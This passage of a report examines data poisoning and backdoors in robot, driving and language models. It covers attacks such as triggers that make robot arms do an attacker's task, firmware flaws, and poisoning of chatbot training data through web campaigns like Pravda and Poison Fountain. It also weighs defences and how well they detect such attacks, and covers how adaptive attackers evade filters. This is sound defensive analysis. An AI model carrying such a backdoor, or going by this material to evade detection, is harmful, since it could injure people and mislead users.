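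These results correct the earlier papers, but they are less reassuring about physical harm, partly because the researchers studied only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. In a backdoor attack, clean examples may do little to counteract what the model learns about a rare trigger, so the honest majority offers less protection. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% also reflect the difficulty of taking over huge numbers of phones. If a manufacturer trained a model across 100,000 cars, 0.1% would be 100 cars, which a determined attacker might be able to take over. Shejwalkar and colleagues' examples of systems that use federated learning don't control moving machines; they predict words, recognise speech and assess credit risks.

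### Insiders and ready-made models

Insiders have the easiest access. Carlini and colleagues leave them out by assuming that everyone who publishes or maintains a dataset is honest. But an employee who can edit driving data may, like the technician Guo and colleagues imagined, have simpler means of sabotage, such as editing the software that controls the brakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue similarly that an insider with access to a large share of the phones could probably control the server too.

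An outsider can get around a company's controls if the company starts from somebody else's model. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned the public version of SmolVLA on their own recordings. A backdoor in the community data used to train that version might reach robot arms whose owners had checked every recording they made. The backdoor would first have to survive fine-tuning, which weakened but did not remove the road-sign backdoor in Gu and colleagues' study.

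Scraped web data is also most likely to reach machines through ready-made models, because developers often build robot models on general models of images and text. MolmoAct2's training data include web material directly. No published experiment appears to have traced the effect of a planted web page or image to a robot's movement.

### Changing the model or the firmware instead

An attacker can create a backdoor without poisoned data by swapping the model file. Altering the firmware, the built-in software that runs the machine, can have a similar effect, since altered firmware could load a different model or ignore the model's commands.

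NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how attackers could tamper with the firmware of legged robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. They could obtain the key material that protects firmware updates, alter an update, and have the robot accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree offered on 26 February 2026, and the entry lists several versions of its Go1 and Go2 robot dogs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the same flaw, rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and attributes it to a cryptographic key built into the software. In MITRE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026), the original catalogue entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that a demonstration of the flaw exists and rates its technical impact as total.

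When the entry appeared, nobody had published a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, which was an important obstacle to an attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* describes a separate flaw in the Go2 that requires less cooperation from the owner. Someone on the same network could store a program on the robot without a password, and the program would run with full privileges when the owner pressed a certain button on the controller.

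Neither record mentions training data or an injury. For an attacker targeting one particular robot, flaws like these are a far more direct route than uploading hundreds of demonstrations and hoping the manufacturer uses them. Poisoning makes more sense against many machines at once, or against a company that protects its software well. A digital signature can expose altered firmware if the manufacturer keeps the signing key secret, but not a poisoned model that the manufacturer itself trained and signed.

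## Tests of defences and of safety systems that limit harm

A digital signature on the finished model file can't show whether the training data was poisoned, so a manufacturer also has to look for poison in the data, limit its influence during training, search the trained model for a backdoor, or monitor the model while the machine runs. If these defences fail, a brake, a force limit or an automatic shutdown may still prevent an injury.

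### Provenance records and file hashes

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who labelled it and any later changes. A hash ties the record to one exact version of the file. Comparing hashes would reveal swapped web images. It would also expose an annotator who pasted traffic cones into a carmaker's photographs, if the carmaker had kept hashes of the originals.

Both methods assume that each example was sound when its record began. A photograph of a staged roadside scene has a valid hash, and so does a false lane marking from the labelling company. A volunteer who uploads a poisoned robot demonstration can truthfully say where it came from.

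The records may be more useful after an incident. If investigators find 20 wrong lane markings from one supplier, the developer can remove everything that supplier delivered and retrain the model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend careful data sourcing and checks on where models come from, but they consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. The programme tested trained models, so this recommendation is advice and not a test result.

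### Filtering out suspicious examples

Filters are meant to find poisoned examples before the final model is trained. Wenger and colleagues tested two filters on their set of face photographs, which used physical objects as triggers. Both filters train a model on the suspect data, then examine how that model represents each example internally.

Activation Clustering compares which neurons (the small computing units of a network) respond to each example. It depends on triggered examples activating different neurons from clean examples with the same label. It caught 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, but wrongly flagged an even larger share of the clean ones, 58% to 74%. The researchers found that the two kinds of photograph activated largely the same neurons, probably because a model trained on ordinary pictures already has features for things like sunglasses.

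Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in the same internal data. It caught 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without them lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%. This small effect is unsurprising, because removing 43% of about 140 poisoned photographs leaves about 80. Those would still make up about 16% of the data if all 430 clean photographs remained, and the attack worked well when 15% to 25% of the data was poisoned.

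If an attack needs $m$ poisoned examples to get through and the filter removes a share $d$ of them, the attacker has to supply

$$\frac{m}{1-d}$$

examples. For an attack that needs 250, a filter that catches 43% raises the number to about 440, one that catches 90% raises it to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. An imperfect filter can therefore stop someone who is able to contribute only a few examples. The formula assumes that all the poisoned examples are equally easy to catch.

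Robot developers could also use a program to check whether each recording ends with the labelled task completed, which is simpler and doesn't depend on a model's internal data. This would expose the attack by Zhou and colleagues, in which the instruction stays the same but the recorded arm does something else. For example, a recording labelled "put the bowl on the plate" would fail the check if the bowl wasn't on the plate at the end. The check would miss a demonstration that completes the task but includes one dangerous movement on the way.

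### Training that limits the poison's influence

Some training methods leave suspicious examples in the dataset but reduce their effect. One is to fit the model only to the examples that agree with it best:

$$\min_{\theta,\,S}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{with } |S|=n$$

Here $S$ is a subset of $n$ examples. The algorithm alternates between fitting the model and choosing the $n$ examples with the smallest errors. The trimming defence for warfarin dosing works on this principle.

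In the invented warfarin example, four false records of 80-year-olds taking 45 mg a week tilted the line so that it recommended 32.5 mg instead of 25 mg. The false records lie 12.5 mg from that line and the genuine 80-year-olds 7.5 mg from it, so trimming the four largest errors removes exactly the false records. With seven false records, however, the line passes closer to them than to the four genuine 80-year-olds, and trimming would discard the genuine patients first. The method assumes that genuine data dominate the fit, and the developer also has to guess how many records to trim.

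Backdoors are harder to remove by discarding training examples with large errors. Once a model has learned to associate a yellow note with speed-limit signs, it fits the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones. The poisoned examples have large errors only early in training, so a defence has to detect them then.

Developers also enlarge their datasets with altered or artificial examples, a practice called augmentation. Flipping and cropping images weakened several older clean-label attacks. Some researchers expected generated examples to clean the data too, since a generator should reproduce the most common features of its training data, and those are normally harmless.

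*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* tested this idea and found the opposite. The researchers trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, with 1,500 training examples of each. They poisoned up to 40% of the examples of one kind by randomly deleting half the points in each poisoned object, without changing the labels. The classifier trained either directly on this data or on the output of a generator that had learned from it.

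| Share of the attacked class that was poisoned | Attack success, original objects | Attack success, generated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

These rates understate the damage because they divide the additional missed objects by all 600 test objects, and only half of those belonged to the attacked class. At 40% poisoning, the classifier trained on generated objects missed about 35% of that class, while the other classifier missed about 12%.

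The experiment is weak evidence about driving. The objects came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed shapes, not from lidar recordings of roads. The generated objects replaced the originals of the attacked class, whereas a developer would probably mix the two. The experiment also didn't include a backdoor. The researchers estimate that the attack's impact on a car's decisions would rise from 4% to 13%, but they got these numbers from a diagram of the car's systems and set the strength of some links in it by hand.

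### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that buys a model often can't see its training data, so it has to inspect the model itself. Neural Cleanse, the third defence that Wenger and colleagues tested, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label $c$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to any image:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

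The mask $m$ marks the pixels to replace, $\delta$ is the replacement pattern, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign, while other labels need much larger patches, the model probably has a backdoor.

Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the models with dot stickers as the trigger, 30% of those with white tape and 10% of those with sunglasses. It missed every model with a bandana or either of the two tattoos. The trigger's size can't be the only reason for the misses, because the tattoos were small. Han and colleagues could not use Neural Cleanse on their lane detection models, because those models output lines instead of labels.

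TrojAI tested this kind of inspection on a much larger scale. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020 and ran it as a series of competitions with a public leaderboard. Teams submitted software that had to tell clean models from backdoored ones, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran it on data the teams had not seen. The tasks included image classification, language processing, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

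Two approaches proved most useful. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but in large models the backdoor's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, the method used by Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

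The competitions mostly used strong backdoors. In one language round, a backdoored model was included only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors separated these models perfectly from clean ones. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the performance of these four varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. The usual measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, typically fell by less than 0.05.

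This uncertainty matters for physical systems, where triggers such as real traffic cones often work less reliably. The models may have learned the backdoors weakly, but poor viewing conditions or a slipped grasp could also explain the failures. Even so, an attacker targeting a large fleet may accept a weak backdoor that is harder to find.

Clean models also caused false alarms, because an accidental shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, can trigger a detector in the same way as a backdoor. Finding the shortcut is still useful to a safety engineer, since it could also cause an accident, but the buyer can't tell from the alarm whether anyone attacked the model.

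Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for images often failed on language, and that many detectors were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. A robot maker therefore can't assume that a detector that scored well in one of these rounds would work on its own model.

### Retraining and pruning

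If an inspection raises suspicion, the developer can discard the model or try to repair it. One repair method, pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger. The developer then fine-tunes the remaining network to restore its accuracy.

Han and colleagues pruned a single layer of SCNN, one of their four poisoned lane detection models. If pruning had removed the backdoor, accuracy on images with cones would have risen towards its level on clean images.

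| Neurons pruned, out of 1,024 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with cones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 150 | 94.0% | 70.7% |
| 250 | 92.5% | 69.5% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 63.4% |

Accuracy with cones stayed near 70% until the model began to fail on ordinary roads as well. Apparently, either the neurons that responded to the cones were also useful for normal lane detection, or the backdoor was in other layers. The researchers don't report separate figures for the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning, so this was not a complete test of the method.

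Fine-tuning on clean data alone was only moderately effective against the white-box attack by Huang and colleagues. They tested this defence in simulation, on the OpenVLA-OFT robot model and one group of tasks.

| Training on clean demonstrations | Attacker's task completed, trigger present | Proper task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
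| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

Most of the fall in the attack's success rate came in the first 1,000 steps, and the next 4,000 mainly made the arm worse at its proper tasks. Huang and colleagues suspect that this general decline explains some of the fall. If the attacker's task had suffered in the same proportion as the proper tasks, its success rate would have gone from 86.4% to about 82%, a drop that would account for about a third of the total reduction.

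The attacker controlled the original training and designed it to make the backdoor strong. A backdoor planted through data alone might be easier to remove. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of one language-model backdoor to nearly zero, but that does not show what would happen in a robot.

Training works much better if the developer knows the trigger. *TMT* (2026), a paper on protecting robot models, describes a repair that uses pairs of simulated scenes, one with the trigger and one without. A copy of the poisoned model chooses actions from the clean scene, where it behaves normally, and a second copy learns to choose the same actions in both scenes. The repaired models completed their proper tasks in 92% to 96% of triggered trials, up from almost none. Their success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

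This result is preliminary, and the repair doesn't work against a trigger that nobody has found. But after an incident, a manufacturer that had identified the trigger might be able to fix a whole fleet without retraining from scratch. Reese and colleagues warn that even after a repair, defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Detection while the machine runs

A backdoor is easier to detect while it is active, but the detector then has very little time. STRIP, the fourth defence that Wenger and colleagues tested, blends each incoming image with several clean ones. An ordinary image's label should change from blend to blend, while a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's label. When set to flag 5% of clean images by mistake, STRIP caught only 11% to 41% of images with physical triggers. Stickers and tattoos fade when blended with another picture, unlike the bright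 digital patterns STRIP was designed to detect.

Another defence is to degrade every image slightly in the hope of destroying the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested compression and blurring on a simulated robot arm. The arm still completed the attacker's task in 75.2% of triggered trials with compression and 72.6% with blurring. Its normal performance fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. A physical object is usually still recognisable in a slightly blurred picture.

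The detector in *TMT* monitors a robot model's internal calculations instead. A vision-language-action model converts the camera image and the instruction into tokens, here lists of numbers, and changes them step by step in a series of layers. One part of the detector learns what the tokens normally look like. The other learns how they normally change between layers. If $H_\ell$ is the set of tokens at layer $\ell$, the scaled change to the next layer is

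$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ adjusts for the fact that some layers change the tokens more than others. A small network $g_\phi$ predicts this change, and the detector calculates the score

$$s=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{i\in I_K}\big\lVert\,[g_\phi(H_\ell,\ell)-\Delta_\ell]_i\,\big\rVert^2$$

from the $K$ tokens with the largest prediction errors, each of which consists of $d$ numbers. An alarm sounds when either part's score exceeds a limit set from normal runs. The method assumes that the developer has trustworthy recordings of the robot working without a trigger and can read the model's internal values.

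The researchers trained the detector on normal runs of three simulated tasks and tested it on other tasks. Besides BadVLA and GoBA, they used DropVLA, an attack that makes the gripper open. A query is one round in which the model processes its view of the scene and generates its next few actions.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs flagged by mistake | Average delay before the alarm |
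|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, arm fails its task | 100% | 0.6% | None |
| GoBA, arm does the attacker's task | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 queries |
| DropVLA, gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 queries |

These results are better than those of the ten other detectors in the comparison. Two of the others also caught every BadVLA run, but no other detector with a low false-alarm rate caught more than about 15% of GoBA runs or 26% of DropVLA runs. Detectors that look for clumsy or unusual movement tend to miss these attacks because an arm carrying out the attacker's task can move as smoothly as one doing its job.

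On unfamiliar tasks, however, the detector needs an earlier incident to work this well, because the layer to monitor is selected after the token check has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task. For DropVLA, the token check alone caught 15.2% of runs on unfamiliar tasks, so the first attack on a robot might go unnoticed if it happened during one.

The delay could also make an alarm useless. If each query covered eight movements and the arm made 20 movements a second, 5.7 queries would take about 2.3 seconds, and a knife would have landed by then. At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that did 200 tasks a day would stop about 17 times a day for no reason, and its owner might switch the detector off.

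The researchers also tested the detector against GoBA on a real robot arm, using two unfamiliar pick-and-place tasks with 30 runs each. The detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 60 normal runs. If that is the number, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. A much simpler detector called RND also got a perfect result, although in simulation it had caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs and flagged 37.4% of normal ones. The real-arm test was probably too easy to show how well either detector would work in a busy kitchen or warehouse. It also didn't measure whether stopping the arm after an alarm would have prevented harm.

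### Safeguards outside the model

Safety equipment has to prevent a dangerous action or reduce its consequences, but it doesn't have to detect poisoning. The experiments described so far provide little direct evidence about such equipment.

| Safeguard | What it could limit | Evidence with a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Second type of sensor | Missed obstacles | Argued |
| Independent emergency brake | Collisions with something ahead | Argued; absent from the driving simulations |
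| Speed and force limits | Injuries from a robot arm | Argued |
| Plant interlock | Overpressure, overheating, overflow | Worked in a simulated chemical plant |
| Staged release | The number of machines affected | Argued |
| Human supervision | Slow or obvious errors | Argued |

An interlock stops a process automatically when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In the chemical-plant simulation by Kravchik and colleagues, the safety shutdown still worked in every case after the poisoning. Engineers had set the limits, so poisoning the training data could not change them. But the attacker wanted to cause a shutdown, so the simulation did not test an attempt to prevent one. An interlock would also fail if it read the same falsified sensor as the controller, which is a reason to give it its own sensor.

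A second type of sensor could help against the lidar backdoor that hid a car with luggage on its roof. Suppose the poisoned lidar model misses the car 95% of the time and a clean camera model misses it 5% of the time. If their errors are independent and the automated vehicle brakes when either model reports an obstacle, it fails to detect the car about 4.8% of the time (0.95 × 0.05). But developers often label camera and lidar recordings together. Deleting one box around a car could then teach both models to ignore it, and the second sensor would add almost no protection. The developer therefore needs separately checked training data as well as different hardware. Braking when either model reports an obstacle also leads to more needless braking, which can cause a crash.

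An emergency brake might need little room to prevent a crash like the one that Burbano and colleagues describe in detail, in which the victim's car was going 19 km/h, or 5.3 m/s, faster than the car ahead. If the car ahead kept a steady speed, a brake with a deceleration of 8 m/s² would need

$$\frac{5.3^2}{2\times 8}\approx 1.8\text{ metres}$$

to remove the difference, plus about 1.6 metres for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The attacker's rhythmic manoeuvre would make the real requirement larger. A brake that relies on the poisoned vision model might not see the obstacle at all.

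Limits on a robot arm's speed and force apply whatever the reason for a movement. The arm's kinetic energy is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, so halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A slower arm also gives people more time to step away. The limits protect people less if the arm is holding something sharp or hot, which can injure someone with little force. A force limit also can't stop a gripper from dropping a heavy object.

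Staged release means installing a new model on a few machines before the rest of the fleet. It can reveal triggers that occur by accident. In the example of the double-passing manoeuvre, a car encountered the trigger by chance about once every 38 days. Ten test cars driving for 30 days would together encounter it about eight times, and sudden swerves would be hard to miss. If the trigger were a thousand times rarer, the same test would have only about a 0.8% chance of encountering it. Staged release therefore protects well against common triggers but poorly against one that only the attacker displays.

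A human supervisor is more likely to stop a slow error than a sudden one. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 72 km/h travels 30 metres before responding. A doctor reviewing a drug dose has more time but must notice that a plausible number is wrong. Supervisors may also pay less attention after months without an incident, and a backdoored system would run normally until someone activated the backdoor.

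### Adaptive attackers and several layers of defence

Many published defences perform well until an attacker designs poisoned examples to evade them. Someone who knows which filter a developer uses can test poisoned examples on a copy of it before submitting them. A trivial change in punctuation got most of one tool's generated text past the filters for web data. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks, and they call for defences against triggers that adapt. Detection rates measured against attackers who did not know about the defence are therefore best read as upper limits.

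The usual reply is that the attacker must get past every layer, and that avoiding one can make it harder to avoid another. There is some evidence for this. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, halving an already small share of poisoned demonstrations made the arm complete the attacker's task far less often, partly because only half of the tasks then had a poisoned demonstration. An attacker who adds less poison to get past a filter may therefore end up with a backdoor that rarely works. Similarly, a larger trigger is easier for a camera to detect from far away, but people are also more likely to notice it.

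The argument for layered defences is only convincing if the layers fail for different reasons. Three detectors that each miss half of all attacks would together miss one in eight if their errors were independent. But if all three assume that a trigger looks unusual, the same everyday object might get past all of them, and together they could still miss half. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, ordinary objects used as triggers defeated a model inspection, two data filters and a runtime detector, which suggests that defences do share this weakness.

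Safeguards outside the model, such as a force limit or an interlock, offer more variety because they don't depend on recognising the trigger. An attacker who knows the limit still can't exceed it through poisoned data, provided that the model can't change it. But the attacker could make the machine do something harmful within the limit, such as let go of a knife or drift slowly out of a lane. Engineers can look for such actions without knowing whether the model has been poisoned, by asking what the machine could do if its model gave the worst possible command at the worst moment.

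## Recorded poisoning of deployed systems

Researchers planted almost all of the poison described so far, usually in their own copies of a dataset. A few attacks on working systems are also on record, but lists of them often mix successful poisoning with failed attempts, laboratory demonstrations and incidents of other kinds. A documented case should meet four conditions:

1. Someone corrupted data on purpose.
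2. The corrupted data were among those that the model learned from.
3. The deployed model behaved differently as a result.
4. The change had a known consequence.

The first condition excludes accidents, and the second excludes attacks that only alter a model's input. A case can also fail the test because nobody published the evidence, so failing doesn't prove that no poisoning took place. The table applies the test to five incidents and to one similar attack on a map service.

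| Case | Intent | Corrupted learning data | Changed model | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, 2016 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Microsoft withdrew the bot |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes | Attempted | Not reported | None reported |
| VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files | Unknown | Reported | Reported, but doubtful | Security products mislabelled broken files |
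| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Chatbots repeated false claims, at least partly through web searches |
| Poison Fountain, a protest campaign, 2026 | Yes | Reached a web archive | Unknown | None measured |
| False traffic jam on Google Maps, 2020 | Yes | No, live data | No | The map showed a jam on an empty street |

No account of these cases mentions an injury or damaged property, and only Tay comes close to meeting all four conditions.

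### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. The bot imitated the casual speech of young Americans, and Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, as the BBC's *Tay* reports.

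Microsoft's own account shows that the attack was deliberate. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld pointed out at the time that he did not explain how the attack worked. A company spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean poisoning or something simpler.

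The simpler possibility is that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and it did, which involves no learning. It would be poisoning if the repeated sentences then entered Tay's training data and Tay later used them in conversations with other people. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the incident as poisoning. According to a copy of the entry, PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, Tay used its conversations as training data and gave other users offensive replies they had not asked for.

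The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) also reports that some of the offensive tweets were Tay's own and not repetitions. This supports the ATLAS version but doesn't prove it, because a chatbot's original training data or a user's message can also lead it to produce an offensive reply. Microsoft could have settled the question by comparing Tay's replies to the same harmless messages before and after the attack, but these accounts don't include such a comparison. Tay is therefore a probable case of poisoning, although people often cite it as certain.

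If Tay did learn from strangers within hours, its attackers avoided most of the obstacles to poisoning driving data. Nobody filtered the conversations, and Microsoft didn't test a new version before the public used it. A carmaker normally trains and tests a model before releasing it. The industrial alarm detectors that operators retrain on recent sensor readings are more like Tay, though their retraining is slower and an attacker needs control of a sensor.

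### Gmail's spam filter

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and the filter can learn from these reports. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account by a Google researcher who worked on anti-abuse defences, the most advanced groups of spammers regularly try to exploit this by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

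This is poisoning with false labels, and it aims to change the filter's general idea of spam. Honest reports counteract it, so the attacker needs a large share of the data. One of the defences that Bursztein recommends is to limit how many examples each user can contribute. If honest users send $H$ reports and the attacker has $m$ accounts that each send $r$ reports, a limit of $c$ reports per account reduces the attacker's share to

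$$\frac{m\min(r,c)}{H+m\min(r,c)}$$

Suppose honest users send 100,000 reports and a spammer sends 1,000 from each of 100 accounts. Without a limit, half of the reports are false. With a limit of five reports per account, the false share drops to about 0.5%, and the spammer would need 20,000 accounts to bring it back to half. But spammers can buy accounts, and Bursztein notes that limits on account activity have helped create a black market in them. The limit would also be a weaker defence against a backdoor, which may need only a few hundred examples however many honest ones there are.

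Bursztein also advises developers to run a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences before launch. Developers should also require the new filter to classify a fixed, hand-checked set of attacks and normal messages correctly. Carmakers could use both methods, but neither would reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear in the test data.

He doesn't report that any of the four attempts changed the filter or let more spam through. A company has little reason to publicise a successful attack on its own product, so his silence is weak evidence that they failed. The case still shows that criminals will try repeatedly to poison a model when they can profit from it and the model accepts feedback from the public. It also shows that a developer who watches for such attempts can notice them, at least when they involve huge numbers of reports.

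Another of his examples doesn't fit the definition of poisoning used here. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its position in app stores. The ratings would count as poisoned training data only if a model learned from them, and a store can rank apps directly by their ratings without a model.

### VirusTotal

People upload suspicious files to the website VirusTotal to have many companies' security products check them, and the companies can use the files to improve their products. ATLAS lists an attack through this site, and PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* copies the entry. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone had uploaded many samples of it within a short time. Several companies' products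 classified these "mutant" files as the ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run.

The entry describes this as poisoning of the data that detection models use, but the labels on the mutants can't show that the models changed. The mutants closely resembled the real ransomware, so a model that detects similar code might have given them the same label before it was trained on them. Better evidence would be an unrelated file that a product classified correctly before it was trained on the mutants and wrongly afterwards.

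The attacker is also unknown. Someone may have wanted to confuse the detectors, or may only have been testing a program that generates malware variants. The reported consequence was minor because mislabeling a file that doesn't run causes no physical harm.

### Malware in a model repository

Security companies sometimes count very different incidents as poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* supports its claim that the threat is "no longer theoretical" with the *Nature Medicine* experiment on medical misinformation, which was a laboratory simulation, and with malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the most popular trending model repository on Hugging Face.

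Malware is code that runs on the computer of whoever opens or installs it. It can steal passwords or files even if the model that comes with it was trained only on clean data. A poisoned model contains no malicious program for a virus scanner to find, because the behaviour the attacker wants is produced by the model's parameters, which are ordinary numbers. Removing the malware from the computer ends an ordinary infection, but a developer with a poisoned model has to repair or replace the model itself.

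Malware could still be the first step in a poisoning attack if it let an intruder edit the training data on a developer's computer. Finding the malware shows only that such an edit was possible, so confirming the attack would also require evidence that the data was changed.

### Pravda

Pravda is a network of automated websites that spread pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* summarises research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it found the sites so unpleasant for people to use that automated readers seemed to be the main audience. The group had earlier introduced the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with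 false stories to influence the answers of large language models.

Leaked plans from another Russian operation are more direct evidence of intent than an awkward website. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes these plans, which Bloomberg had reported on. They came from the Social Design Agency, which the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned. The plans included reference websites designed for collection into AI training datasets, and an operation aimed at Germany with more than 200,000 web pages. If the documents are genuine, people in Russia intended to poison training data, but this doesn't show that any model learned from the result.

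A chatbot can repeat a claim from Pravda in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the answer $y$ to a question $q$ is then

$$y = f_\theta\big(q, R(q)\big)$$

where $R(q)$ is the text of the pages that the search finds and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If a Pravda page is part of $R(q)$, the chatbot can repeat it although the parameters have never changed. Removing the page from the search results ends the effect. Poisoning would require Pravda's articles to have changed $\theta$ during training, and the chatbot could then repeat their claims with the search switched off.

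Most of the evidence concerns chatbots' web searches rather than their training data. In a NewsGuard test, ten chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network in more than 33% of cases, and seven of them cited specific Pravda articles as sources. A link to a specific article suggests that the chatbot had just retrieved it. An answer without a link could come from either a search or the training data.

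In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election that year. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. The share of answers citing hostile sources didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly attribute the citations to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so a hostile citation doesn't necessarily indicate a false claim.

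The German broadcaster NDR also found few references to the Pravda network. The chatbots it queried cited Pravda as a source for 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between these results and NewsGuard's. NewsGuard looked for false stories that the network had spread, whereas these results concern an election, which many reliable sites cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search may find almost nothing except pro-Kremlin pages. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of the relevant answers. The questions were chosen because the models were likely to fail on them, so this rate is weak evidence of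 how often they fail in normal use.

The American Sunlight Project estimated that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. It got this total by multiplying several rough figures. For example, it used Google searches to estimate how much of chatbot users' interest in news concerns Ukraine, although people may ask a chatbot different things. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show whether the models had learned from Pravda.

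Researchers could test whether models learned from Pravda during training by choosing a false story, switching off web search, and asking models trained before and after its publication about it. The story would have to be unique to the Pravda network, since other sites also publish Kremlin claims. Graf and colleagues have shown in a simulation that planted web text could get into training data, so poisoning by Pravda is plausible but unproven.

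### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain write on their website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reported the statement in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, published in January 2026, a week after the launch. The organisers ask website owners to hide links to faulty text and code where the programs that collect training data will find them. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies.

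The campaign has supporters, but much of its activity comes from one person. Zhang and colleagues, who traced the faulty documents into the Common Crawl web archive, also studied the campaign's Reddit forum. The service's developer had written 53.6% of the posts with a known author and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the discussions, and doubts about this appeared in 16.3%.

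The poison reached the archive, but only in 14 documents, ten of which contained code. All ten passed the public code filters that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, those filters come from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, and process files from software repositories, not web pages. The code would therefore reach them only if somebody uploaded it to a repository, which another protest tool, Slopinator, can do automatically.

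The share of Poison Fountain's ordinary text that survived filtering ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of public filters. The filters removed text mostly because it looked like technical documentation, and one set removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate.

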